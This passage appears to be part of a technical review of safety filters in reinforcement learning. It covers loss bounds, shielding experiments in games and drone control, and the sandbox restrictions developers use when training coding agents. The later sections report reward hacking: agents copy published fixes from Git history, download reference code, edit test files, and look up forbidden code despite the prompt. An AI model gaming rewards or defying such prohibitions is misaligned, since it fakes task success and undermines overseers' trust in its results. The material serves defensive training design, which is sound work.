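The first bracket is at most $e$. If $D$ is the largest shortfall in any state, the second term is at most $\gamma D$. Therefore $D \le e + \gamma D$, which rearranges to

$$D \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The best policy under the filter does at least as well as $\pi$, so the filter reduces the discounted return by at most this much. With $e = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most 0.5, because the agent loses at most 0.05 per step and the discount weights add up to 10.

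The bound becomes loose over long horizons. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it rises to 5, which is useless if a task's reward is at most 1, and without discounting it is infinite. Applying the shortfall equation repeatedly gives a tighter bound, because only steps where the filter blocks the best action add to the loss. If an agent following $\pi$ meets two such steps per rollout on average, it loses at most 0.1, even without discounting.

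The false-positive rate doesn't appear in the bound. A filter could block 90% of safe actions without lowering the best return a safe policy can achieve, if each blocked action had an equally good substitute that the filter allowed.

### One blocked deletion in a two-state example

Suppose an agent fixes a long series of bugs in the same project, one per step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. In the "stale" state, the old build folder remains and only half of the fixes pass, so each fix earns 0.5 on average. Deleting the folder takes one step, earns nothing and leads to the "clean" state, where every fix passes and earns 1. The project then stays clean.

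The clean state is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. From the stale state, an agent that deletes the folder at once gets $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, while one that never deletes it gets $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$.

| What the filter allows | Best policy from the stale state | Return |
|---|---|---|
| All safe actions | Delete the folder, then fix bugs | 9.0 |
| No deletion, but a two-step workaround that moves the folder | Move the folder, then fix bugs | 8.1 |
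| Neither deletion nor moving | Keep fixing bugs with the old folder in place | 5.0 |

With no workaround, the filter lowers the value of the best available policy from 9 to 5. Longer training can't recover the loss, because the agent never reaches the clean state. A learning algorithm that converges will converge to the policy worth 5.

This loss equals the bound. If an agent without the filter fixes one more bug before deleting the folder, it gets $0.5 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.6$, which is 0.4 less than it would get by deleting it immediately. So $e = 0.4$, and the bound is $0.4/(1-0.9) = 4$. The total loss is ten times the loss from a single delay because the filter blocks the deletion at every step.

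With 100 more harmless commands that change nothing, the filter would block less than 1% of safe state-action pairs, but the loss would still be 4.

### Where a coding agent departs from the theorem

The theorem requires a known failure set. For the car, the distance to the nearest obstacle determines whether a state is a failure. For a coding agent, deleting a branch is a failure if a colleague still needs it and routine if nobody does, and the files in the sandbox may not show which is true. The state would have to include backups, permissions and the user's intentions. Hunt and colleagues could assume that their camera system located each relevant object to within a known error, but there is no comparable error bound for estimates of what a user meant.

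Failure must also be avoidable with certainty. Downloading even a reputable library carries a tiny risk that someone has tampered with it, so a strict reading could make almost every useful command unsafe, or leave $\Omega^*$ empty. Other shields limit the probability of harm instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes a shield with a setting that blocks nothing at 0 and allows only the safest actions at 1, and warns that the shield may become too restrictive. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an optimal policy inside its shield yields a safe policy whose return is close to the best possible under the risk limit.

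A safe start is the easiest assumption to satisfy, because developers can begin each rollout from a fresh copy of the same sandbox. The assumption could still fail if that copy contained a malicious package, or a running process that would cause harm whatever the agent did.

A frozen sandbox also comes close to a fixed environment. A live package server doesn't, because its contents change, and retraining the filter partway through also changes the environment. Even in a fixed environment, the convergence guarantee applies only to algorithms that would converge without a filter. Oh and colleagues give examples such as tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for every state and action. A language model can't try every command in every state. The racing-game models that Çağatan and Zhao trained with GRPO settled on a poor strategy without any filter, so an agent may not find the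 best policy even when it is available.

The assumption of a perfect filter is the furthest from practice. In the stress test of Anthropic's classifier described earlier, both error rates were well above zero, although the testers had chosen difficult cases. False negatives remove the safety guarantee, while false positives leave only the loss bound, and calculating $e$ requires knowing the value of the blocked actions. Refusing a command instead of replacing it is less of a problem for the theorem. If doing nothing is always safe, a refusal fits the definition, with "do nothing and show a denial" as the replacement action.

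When a filter relies on uncertain risk estimates, developers can loosen it to keep the best policy available, but this allows more risk. *ProSh* (2025) calculates this trade-off for an agent with a limit $d$ on its expected cost from unsafe events. If the risk estimate is wrong by at most $\Delta$, raising the limit to $d + 2\Delta$ is enough for some shielded policy to match the best policy within the original limit. The actual cost could then reach $d + 2\Delta + \Delta/(1-\gamma_c)$, where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With $\Delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma_c = 0.9$, that is 0.12 above the original limit.

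Finally, the agent must use the same filter after training, since it may still propose harmful actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows that, without the filter, a policy's probability of failure is at most its probability of failure with interventions plus the probability that it takes an action that would have triggered one. This upper limit is low only if the agent has mostly stopped proposing such actions.

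The theorem also doesn't cover the opposite case, where developers train the agent without a filter and add one at release. Even a perfect filter could then block steps that the agent's plans depend on, and the agent would have had no chance to learn the best safe alternative.

### When replacing actions distorts learning

Even if the best safe policy remains available, replacing actions can make it harder to learn. Filters for robots often replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that in Q-learning, which chooses the action with the highest estimated value, the closest safe action may not be the best one. Choosing the highest-valued action in the safe set fixes this. The paper also shows that policy gradients are generally biased if the calculation ignores the replacement. For policies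 that sample their actions, the correction is to calculate the gradient for the action the agent proposed but use the result of the action that ran. GRPO already does something similar for coding agents, since it adjusts the probability of the command the agent wrote according to the reward that followed.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe a further problem called action aliasing. If the filter replaces several unsafe proposals with the same safe action, they earn the same return, so the agent can't tell which was closest to being safe. The proposed remedies include a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, an extra term in the policy's training objective, and a separate network that predicts future penalties. The results depend heavily on the task. With one algorithm, the largest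 penalty tested improved the average return on a drone-balancing task from −49.4 to −42.8 but worsened it on a pendulum task from −11.5 to −45.5. Hunt and colleagues choose replacements at random because a fixed replacement would make unsafe actions indistinguishable from the safe one. A coding agent faces the same problem if every refused command returns the same denial message, and there is no obvious way to measure how far `rm -rf build/` is from the nearest permitted command.

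## Experiments with filtered learners in games and control tasks

The bound on lost return depends on the value of the blocked actions, which nobody can calculate for a shell. In games and simulated vehicles, researchers can measure a filter's effect by training the same learner with and without it. Filters usually helped in these experiments because they prevented exploration that ended in crashes. They hurt performance when the reward was close to the danger or when the filter overestimated the risk.

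### Two-player Snake under four training conditions

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, from December 2022, is an early controlled test. In its version of the arcade game Snake, two snakes share a maze of corridors. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off its opponent, and a head-on collision is a tie. The learner controls one snake and picks a corridor at each crossing, while an already trained agent controls the other.

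While the snake travels towards a crossing, the shield evaluates each corridor the snake could take next. It uses a statistical model of the opponent to compute the probability of a collision within the next 15 steps if the snake takes that corridor and then plays as safely as possible. The shield blocks every corridor whose risk exceeds a threshold, but if all of them exceed it, the shield allows only the safest. At a threshold of 0.01, it can block a corridor with a 2% risk, while at 0.5 it blocks only corridors where a collision is more likely than not.

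The researchers used Q-learning with a neural network to train agents for 270,000 steps under four conditions. One agent had no shield, and one had a plain shield at 0.01. The other two had "informed" shields, at 0.01 and 0.5, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every action they blocked at a crossing, whether or not the agent would have chosen it.

The experiment used two reward schemes in all four conditions. A conservative agent earned 30 points per apple and 100 for winning by apples, but nothing for cutting off the opponent. A reckless agent earned 10 per apple and 100 for any win, which encouraged it to get close to the other snake. The table shows how many of 1,000 games the reckless agent won after training. The shield in the right-hand column always had a threshold of 0.01.

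| Training condition | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield at 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield at 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield at 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

### Missed apples and unfamiliar crashes

During training, agents under the strict 0.01 threshold earned slightly less reward than the agent under the 0.5 threshold. The researchers attribute this to the strict shield keeping the snake away from an apple whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave the opponent time to finish its own apples and win.

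This finding concerns false positives, since the snake needed those apples. But a move with a 2% risk of a crash isn't strictly safe, so whether blocking it was a mistake depends on how much risk the designer accepts. The gap was also small. Because it appeared while the shield was on, it is evidence of lower task success but doesn't show that the agent had failed to learn how to reach apples. The fairest comparison is between the two informed shields, because the researchers never ran the 0.5 threshold without penalties.

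The other finding is that an agent can come to depend on the shield when it hasn't experienced the hazards the shield blocks. The shield prevented nearly all crashes while the agent in the plain 0.01 condition was training. Without the shield, that agent won 698 games, while the agent trained unprotected won 870. With the shield back on, the four agents finished within 19 wins of each other, a spread that chance could easily produce over 1,000 games.

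Penalizing blocked actions recovered part of the loss, raising unshielded wins from 698 to 776 at the same threshold. The researchers suspect the agents learned less from these penalties than from real crashes because each penalty fell on a move that might lead to a collision some steps later, rather than on the move that caused the collision.

A stricter informed shield blocks more apples, but it also issues more penalties, which give the agent more information about danger. When tested without a shield, the reckless agent from the 0.01 informed condition won 35 more games than the one from the 0.5 condition. For the conservative agent, only the strict informed shield clearly reduced collisions after its removal. Relaxing a filter to eliminate false positives could therefore leave an agent less prepared to act without the filter, at least if penalties are the agent's main source of information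 about hazards. The evidence is thin, because the 35-game gap is less than two standard errors and the table seems to cover a single trained agent per condition.

### Where filtering improved learning

In the same study, every shielded agent earned more reward during training than the unshielded one, under both reward schemes. The unshielded snake kept losing early, while the shielded snakes survived long enough to practise the rest of the game. In a simpler experiment with a more basic learner, the shielded agent won 96 of 100 games with its shield still on, compared with 54 for the unshielded agent. Some of that difference comes from the shield preventing crashes during the test.

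Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested whether a drone that will fly with a filter should also train with it. A simulated quadrotor had five seconds to fly a figure-eight, earning up to 1 point at each of 250 time steps for staying close to the path. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so perfect tracking would have broken the limits. The filter simulated the next 20 steps and, if the proposed thrusts would lead to a violation, made the smallest correction that prevented it.

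In the full method, the filter corrected actions during training, every episode began in a state that the filter could keep safe, and the agent received a penalty equal to a fixed weight times the squared size of each correction. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points.

| Training condition | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
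| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, the best filtered agent scored 7% more than an unfiltered agent with no penalty for violations, but only 2% more than one with a penalty. The standard deviations were around 14 points, so the 2% is hard to distinguish from noise. The drop in violations was much clearer, from 82.8% of training steps for unfiltered agents without a penalty to 0.22% for filtered agents.

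Filtered agents also needed less experience. They reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than agents in standard training, and passed a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer interactions. But each training step took about five times as long, so filtered agents needed more computing time to reach a return of 200. In a more detailed simulator, where every step was already slow, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step.

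At a penalty weight of 1, the agent here also came to rely heavily on the filter's corrections to fly, and removing the filter cut the return from 214.1 to 31.2. At a weight of 10, removing the filter left the average return unchanged but made returns vary much more between flights, and every agent still broke the limits without it. A weight of 100 lowered the return to about 202. Too heavy a penalty probably has some of the same effect as too strict a filter, because the agent avoids anything that might trigger a correction.

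Adding a filter only after training raised the reckless snake's wins from 870 to 913 in one study but lowered the drone's return from 222.1 to 200.2 in the other. The snake already lost points for collisions, so the filter mostly prevented mistakes that the snake was trying to avoid. The drone earned points for following a path that left the permitted area, so the filter interrupted what it had learned to do. A coding agent rewarded only for passing tests is in a similar position to the drone if its quickest methods use commands that the filter forbids.

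On a real drone, the agent trained in simulation with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 scored 316.1 out of 375, compared with 263.5 for the agent trained without it. The proportional gain was larger than in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that this was because the filter was more conservative in the real test, which made conditions less like those in which the unfiltered agent had trained. All the drones flew with the filter on, so the result supports training agents under the conditions in which they will be used, but it doesn't show that a more conservative filter is better.

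### Blocking safe actions on purpose

A shield can also speed up learning by blocking actions that are safe but useless. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, built a shield that blocks unsafe actions and any action the designer judges can never be part of the best policy. In a driving task, it stops a car from steering further outwards once the car is more than halfway from the centre of the road to the edge. In FlappyBird, where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, it makes the bird flap when below the next gap and stops it from flapping when above.

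In the driving task, the shielded agent converged in 40 episodes, while the same algorithm without a shield struggled to find a solution. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the shielded agent converged in 200 episodes, and the unshielded one hadn't converged after 500. The gain was smaller in FlappyBird, where the shielded agent took 1,550 episodes and the unshielded one took 1,750, but the shield still saved more than 20 hours of computing.

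Many of these blocks were false positives, since a single outward turn rarely takes a car off the road. They did no harm because the agent didn't need the blocked actions.

That holds only if the designer's judgement is right for the task. In the driving task, the car received no reward for staying on the road and −200 for leaving it, so it lost nothing by keeping to the middle. If the reward had counted lap time, the car might have needed to swing wide before a bend, and the same rule would have blocked a needed action. Developers who write a command filter for a coding agent make a similar judgement about thousands of tasks they haven't seen.

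Politowicz and colleagues also tested an existing type of shield, computed in advance from formal safety rules. In FlappyBird, it prevented every unsafe action, but the agent never learned to solve the game. They describe the shield as a "crutch" on which the agent relied. They also point to a flaw in its design, which credited rewards to the action the agent proposed rather than the one that ran. Because this flaw may have contributed to the failure, the result is weak evidence about how strictness affects learning.

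### Newer experiments that vary strictness

Most of these experiments compare one filter with no filter. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, comes closest to a full test of strictness. The experiments used five small environments with 202 to 2,000 states and trained 100 agents per setting. The shield was given the states each action could lead to but had to estimate the probabilities from the agent's experience. It normally allowed an action only if, by a pessimistic estimate, the agent could still have at least a 95% chance of staying safe for a set number of steps. Increasing the number of steps generally made the shield stricter.

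The effect was largest in an environment called "gravity", where the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can leave early through an exit.

| Shield in the gravity environment | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Estimated, 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Estimated, 50 steps ahead | 19.36 | 13.2% |
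| Estimated, 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Estimated, 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| True probabilities, 100 steps ahead | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The figures for the estimated shields aren't enough to judge whether the added safety justified the lost reward, but comparing them with the shield that used the true probabilities helps. At almost the same level of risk, agents earned 19.86 under the shield with the true probabilities and 8.27 under the estimated shield. Agents under the estimated shield therefore missed more than half of the reward available at that level of safety. Most of this loss probably came from blocks that better information would have removed, though some may have come from having to adapt each time the estimated shield changed.

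An environment called "crossroads" shows the opposite case. The agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long, and the more rewarding one carries a risk of an accident at every step. With a shield lookahead of up to 75 steps, agents took that road, earned 9.57 and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, they took the safe road and earned 5.12 without accidents. The reward fell by almost half even though the shield correctly blocked the dangerous road, so a lower return alone doesn't prove that a filter is too strict.

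The remaining environments were much less sensitive. In "antlion", which has a stationary predator, the reward varied between 4.39 and 6.42 with no steady trend. In an environment with holes to avoid, the reward rose from 48.50 to about 57 as the shield looked further ahead.

In the antlion environment, the researchers also mapped how often agents visited each state in a single run of 10,000 episodes. With two versions of the estimated shield, the agent reached the goal along a few narrow paths, and with another it hardly left the starting area. Agents with no shield, or with a shield based on the true probabilities, explored more widely around their routes.

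An estimated shield's errors can persist because it can't distinguish actions known to be risky from actions with too little data. It may block both, and a blocked action produces no new data. To get around this, the researchers let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield allowed, agents in the gravity and antlion environments missed better routes. The restriction made no significant difference in some other environments, because the first route the agent found was already good enough.

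Too much caution sometimes also reduced safety. In an aircraft environment, pessimistic shields kept the agent on the first tolerable route it found, although a safer one might have existed among states it had rarely visited. In the antlion environment, recomputing the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%. In the environment with holes, however, more frequent updates improved the reward.

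A stricter threshold can also leave reward almost unchanged. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compared risk limits of 1% and 0.1% in a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, with five training runs for each. Agents under both limits reached high reward early. The tighter limit kept them further from the lava, and the map presumably had enough room for them to keep that distance. In the gravity environment, by contrast, the best rewards were next to the hazard.

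Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, measured coverage as the range of goals that an agent learned to reach. They first trained a safety policy in simulation, then let a second policy explore and switched to the safety policy whenever the estimated risk became too high. The method covered a substantial part of the goal space with very few mistakes. Looser switching thresholds improved coverage but made safety far worse. The strict threshold therefore prevented real mistakes, and false positives can't explain all of the missing coverage.

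Two other recent papers compare shields without testing how they affect learning. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) applies shields with different thresholds to a controller that has already finished training. It counts stuck runs, where the shield blocks every action, separately from failed runs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) finds that shields meeting the same safety requirement can differ in how many actions they allow, so a developer may be able to reduce false positives without accepting more risk. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* supports this with training results, since sufficiently permissive filters didn't lower final return in its Safety Gymnasium tests.

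### From a maze to a shell or a browser

The small environments had at most 2,000 states and known probabilities, so researchers could calculate the risk of each action and build a reference shield to compare with the estimated one. Nobody can build that reference for a coding agent working in a shell. If the agent's success rate falls under a stricter filter, the cause could be correct blocks, as at the crossroads, or mistaken ones, as near the gravity well, and researchers can't tell which from the success rate alone.

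The mechanisms probably generalize better than the numerical results. For example, if developers retrain a command classifier only on the outcomes of commands it allowed, it will get no evidence that the blocked ones were harmless. The antlion agents stayed on narrow paths for the same reason.

The loss could be larger or smaller in a shell than in these experiments. The Snake shield always leaves at least one corridor open, and the drone's filter replaces an unsafe thrust with a similar one. A project whose tests need a blocked download may have no alternative, so the games could understate the harm to such tasks. However, a language model can often find another command that does the same job, while the snake is limited to a fixed set of directions.

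Dependence may also differ. The drone relied on its filter because the corrections helped it fly, but a shell filter that returns a denial message does none of the agent's work, so the agent has less to rely on. The agent could still be ignorant of hazards, though a language model has been trained on many warnings about commands like `rm -rf ~`, while the snake had to learn about collisions from scratch. Those warnings are less likely to help with a danger specific to one company's systems.

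The Snake shield receives the full position of both snakes, but a browser filter may receive only a click on a button marked "Submit", which could save a draft or place an order. Some of the browser filter's false positives will come from this missing information, which changing the risk threshold can't supply.

The tasks in these experiments were also narrow. The drone practised the figure-eight that it later flew in the simulated tests, whereas a coding agent must work on unfamiliar projects. The experiments therefore can't show whether practising an action in one project would make up for having it blocked in another. None of them trained some agents under a strict filter and others under a permissive one, then tested both groups without filters on a task that needs a safe action only the strict filter had blocked. The Snake study comes closest, but it counts wins, which depend on both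 collecting apples and avoiding crashes.

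## What developers block when they train coding agents

Developers also restrict coding agents during training, and many of their papers describe what they block and why. The shields in the games prevented crashes, but most restrictions on coding agents are meant to prevent reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. In a typical case, the agent finds the published fix for a bug and copies it.

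### How an agent copies a published fix

Many training tasks are based on bugs that the maintainers of real projects have already fixed. Git stores a project's history as a series of commits, each a saved version of the files. The agent starts from the base commit, the version just before the fix. If the sandbox also contains the later commits, the agent can print the fix with `git show`. For example, an agent asked to correct the order of dates could copy the two changed lines without reading the function, pass the tests, and receive a reward of 1.

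The fix is often online as well. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) describes several cases. Asked to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, the agent installed a newer release and read the corrected source code. For a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, it cloned the latest version. For one in the web framework Django, it read the change history of the original bug ticket.

In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 26 combinations of model and agent software on SusVibes, a benchmark in which the agent rebuilds a feature missing from a project. The sandbox contained the project's Git history and had an open network connection, but the prompt forbade agents to look up the original code. Agents looked it up anyway in 16% of 5,174 runs, and in up to 40% of one model's runs, mostly through the Git history. These tests used finished models, so they don't show how training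 changes this behavior.

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *LEGO-RL* how often agents took three actions in a training system under development, before it had defences. The rates were 4.6% to 20.5% for reading the Git history, 2.4% to 19.4% for editing the test files, and 1.9% for downloading the reference fix.

Training can strengthen the habit quickly. Suppose a task is too hard for the agent to solve honestly, and each of 16 rollouts has a 16% chance of finding and copying the answer. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that at least one copies the answer is $1 - 0.84^{16}$, or 93.9%. Training then strongly reinforces that success, as it does with the workarounds described earlier, so the agent learns only copying from the task.

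### What five systems block

The table adds two systems to the three above: Agent Lightning v1.0, whose screening of training tasks came up earlier, and Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model whose training on software tasks follows the recipe in NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*.

| System | What it blocks | Means | Stated reason | Cost to capability measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super, from NVIDIA | `killall`, `pkill` | Pattern-matching blocklist | The commands could stop training processes on the same machine | Not in the recipe |
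| Agent Lightning v1.0, from He and colleagues | All Git commands, the history, and connections to unlisted services | Disabled commands, hidden history folder, network policy | Agents obtained the original source code | No; the comparison of runs varies how the algorithm calculates advantages and losses |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Commits after the base commit, outside network, leftover build files | Deletion from the sandbox, network isolation | Agents recovered published fixes | Not in its main ablations, which vary grading and one model component |
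| AuraForge, from Wang and colleagues | All earlier history, other copies of the removed code, internet, package managers | Deletion from the sandbox, command filter | Agents retrieved the original feature | Not in its main experiments, which compare sets of security tests |
| LEGO-RL, from Du and colleagues | History during the attempt, downloads of the fix, changes to tests | Single commit, firewall that changes by phase, reversal of test edits | Agents exploited shortcuts to the reward | Not in its main ablations, which vary task difficulty and sandbox speed |

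Only NVIDIA's blocklist is meant to prevent damage, while the other four systems block actions to keep the agent from gaming the reward. Some developers instead restrict the agent by limiting the tools and access they give it. R2E-Gym, a 2025 collection of training environments by Jain and colleagues, gives the agent four tools and no internet access.

### A blocklist that protects the training machine

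NVIDIA's recipe runs each rollout in its own container, a lightweight sandbox with a separate file system. It uses Apptainer because Docker, a common container program, requires administrator rights that users of shared computing clusters typically don't have. Apptainer containers share the host machine's kernel and memory. An agent that runs `pkill python` to stop its own test server could also stop the training run or the server that generates the model's output. A blocklist intercepts such commands by matching patterns in their text.

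Agents sometimes need to stop a process, for example when a test server hangs and occupies the port that the next test needs. If the blocklist covers only commands like `killall` and `pkill`, the agent can still look up the process number and use `kill`, so it loses little practice. The protection is also incomplete, because `kill` could stop the training run too.

NVIDIA says the blocklist is less critical under Docker or Podman, which isolate processes by default. Developers could probably allow both commands there, and the agent could then learn to clean up its own processes without putting anyone else's at risk.

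### Legitimate searches that the same rules stop

Reading the history to copy a fix defeats the purpose of the task, so a block on it is a true positive. But the same commands have ordinary uses in debugging. If the date function used to work, an agent can use `git log -p` to see how each commit changed its file and `git blame` to see which commit last changed a given line. That commit's message may explain the change. The `git bisect` search described earlier also needs the history. None of this reveals the fix if the later commits are missing from the sandbox.

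A rule against Git doesn't distinguish between these uses. The audit by Wang and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how often simple rules would get this wrong. A program scanned every tool call and flagged any that read another revision, downloaded from a code host, installed a specific package version or read installed packages. About a quarter of the runs contained such a call. A language model then read each flagged run and found that the agent had seen the original code in 16% of all runs.

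In about 9% of all runs, or more than a third of the flagged ones, the agent did something on the list without obtaining the answer. A filter built from the same rules would have interrupted those runs. The false-positive rate may be lower, since some of these agents may have looked for the answer and failed to find it. The researchers also designed the scan to flag too much, because the language model would check its results.

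The definition of cheating they used for the audit covered much less than the restrictions they then built. Under that definition, an agent could install the packages the project declares or list the titles of past commits without cheating. But their training sandbox contains no past commits, and its filter blocks package managers.

Blocking lookups also makes training differ from ordinary work, where a developer who meets a bug in pytest should check whether a newer release has fixed it, and upgrading may well be the best answer. Looking up the fix is cheating in training only because the reward is meant for repairing the code. An agent that can't look up fixes gets no practice in these tasks at judging whether a fix applies to the user's version, or at adapting one that doesn't. It may still learn to do this from pretraining or other training tasks.

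### How much history to leave in the sandbox

The systems differ a good deal in how much of Git they leave to the agent.

| Treatment of the history | What the agent can still do | What it can't practise |
|---|---|---|
| Git disabled and history hidden, as in the system of He and colleagues | Search, edit and run the current files | Any use of Git |
| One starting commit, as with Wang and colleagues, and with Du and colleagues during the attempt | Compare its edits with the starting version, undo them, make commits and branches | Tracing a fault or a design decision through past versions |
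| Commits up to the base commit, as in *MiMo-V2.6* | All of the above, plus `git log`, `git blame` and `git bisect` on past versions | Reading later versions |

For fixing bugs, the last of these looks clearly better for learning. It removes the published fix but keeps all earlier history available for legitimate searches. It deletes only later commits and the references to them, so tags on older versions should also remain. Some Python projects read their version number from a Git tag and may fail to build without one.

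Whether the narrower rule works depends on where the answer is. In a repair task taken from a project's real history, the fix comes after the base commit. For AuraForge's tasks, the researchers deleted an existing feature, so earlier commits contain it. Wang and colleagues first hid only the commits that held the reference code, but agents kept exploiting the remaining history because a feature usually develops over many commits by several people. The researchers then removed all the history.

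He and colleagues face a similar problem. Their tasks come from SWE-smith, a dataset whose creators put new bugs into working projects, so an earlier version may contain the correct code. Removing only the commits after the base commit would leave that version readable. Instead of disabling Git, they could have replaced the history with a single commit, which would have let the agent practise comparing and undoing its own changes.

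Developers thus need a strict rule about version history partly because of how they make their tasks. Inserting bugs or deleting features produces many tasks with little effort, but it leaves the answer in the earlier commits. Developers who want an agent to learn to search through history need at least some tasks whose solution was written after the version the agent is given.

Du and colleagues reduce the repository's history to one commit while the agent works and restore it before grading. Tests that read the history can then run normally, and the agent can't use the restored history because its attempt is over. A build that needs an older tag during the attempt can still fail.

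### Closing the network

A network block keeps agents from downloading a fix into the sandbox, but how much it stops depends on whether developers block specific commands or the connections themselves. He and colleagues found agents downloading source code with `wget`, `curl`, `pip` and Python's networking libraries. A command blocklist could cover the first three, but an agent could still download the code with a short Python script. Their network policy blocks every outgoing connection except those to listed services, whatever command the agent uses.

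AuraForge instead blocks access with a command filter, which covers `git clone`, `git remote` and package retrieval with `npm`, `yarn` and `pip download`. An agent could probably get around this kind of filter with a script, unless something else also blocks the connection. LEGO-RL controls the network from a separate, higher-privilege container that the agent can't modify.

A closed network would make many tasks impossible if their tests needed outside libraries. *MiMo-V2.6* avoids this by keeping third-party packages in the sandbox so that the agent can rebuild the project offline. LEGO-RL builds the packages that the tests need into each task's image, a stored copy of the sandbox. This keeps the tasks solvable, but the agent gets no practice installing packages from the network. If the right libraries are always in place, the agent won't learn to choose a compatible version or recover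 from a failed download.

The firewall in LEGO-RL changes its rules between the phases of a task. Developers can use such a firewall to allow a connection during setup or grading but block it while the agent attempts the task. This is less restrictive than cutting the machine off from the network permanently, and it can make a task usable when its setup needs a download. Only the rules in force during the attempt affect what the agent learns.

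A package manager is hard to allow safely because the same command can fetch either a needed library or the answer. In the pytest case, the answer was the next release of the project under repair. A narrower rule could allow the exact versions that a project declares and refuse every version of the project itself, so the agent could practise ordinary installation. The rule would fail where one package contains a copy of another. Wang and colleagues point out that `pip` includes a copy of the networking library `requests`, so a fix to `requests` comes with every installation of `pip`. For such tasks, their remedy is to remove `pip` if the tests can run without it.

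After each removal, the developers check that the security tests still reject the vulnerable version and accept the fixed one, and that the ordinary tests give the expected results. They discard any removal that fails these checks, and they drop a task if its answer remains exposed. The checks protect the grading, but they don't test whether an agent has lost a tool that a legitimate solution might use.

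A closed network also prevents the agent from working with remote repositories, unless developers supply a local substitute. The agent can't fetch a colleague's latest changes, resolve the conflicts they cause, or delete an old branch on the server. Deployed agents do make mistakes in this kind of work, such as the remote branch deletions in Anthropic's log.

### Alternatives to a block

Developers can also let the agent act and withhold the reward if it cheated. In *MiMo-V2.6*, a language model compares the rollouts in a group with mixed results. If it confirms that a successful rollout depended on an outside or leaked answer, it sets that rollout's reward to zero before the algorithm calculates the advantages. An agent that used the history only to understand the bug would keep its reward. Unlike a rule about commands, this check depends on how the agent used the information.

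The grader is expensive and makes mistakes. Grading took about $330,000, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models, though the grader also ranked the quality of the solutions. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training, but Xiaomi also used the deletions and the network isolation, so the results don't show whether the grader would be enough alone.

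Before training, Xiaomi also ran a "hack agent" that searched each sandbox for ways to get the answer. The developers tightened the sandboxes after each round and repeated the search until the hack agent found nothing more. This tests for false negatives, meaning hacks that a sandbox fails to block. The description mentions no comparable search for legitimate actions that the tightening had made impossible, so the procedure could block more of them each round without anyone noticing.

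Developers can keep hints about the fix out of task descriptions without blocking any of the agent's actions. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, reject task descriptions that give away file paths or lines of the fix. They also use controls against hacking while the agent runs.

In Xiaomi's cybersecurity training tasks, the agent must build an input that triggers a known fault in a program. CyberGym, a well-known benchmark for the same skill, supplies the source code but not the compiled program. *MiMo-V2.6* supplies both because a human researcher would run the program under a debugger and inspect its memory. An agent with only the source code could not practise these techniques.

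### Why the scores don't reveal the cost

These papers show what the agents couldn't practise during the training described, but not how much worse the agents became at it. Measuring that would require the comparison described earlier, with a second agent trained under a narrower restriction, but the main comparisons in these papers vary other things. SWE-Master's developers did test the effect of a restriction on Git, as the next section describes.

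Agents still improved a great deal under strict blocks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked Python tasks, the model that He and colleagues trained without Git went from 41.8% to 56.4%. The LEGO-RL model gained 5.8 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on the agent software around it, and reached 70.4% with the best software. Most of what these tests measure can evidently be learned without Git history or an open network. The scores don't show how well the same models would handle a fault that only `git bisect` can locate in reasonable time.

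Repeating a training run with only the blocks removed would give a misleading comparison. Rewards would probably rise because more agents would copy the answer, and the final model might be worse at repairing code. A fair comparison would need sandboxes that allow legitimate searches but don't contain the fix. For real bug reports, a commit history that stops at the base commit nearly meets this requirement. The agents trained with and without the blocks would then need to be tested on tasks where searching the history helps.

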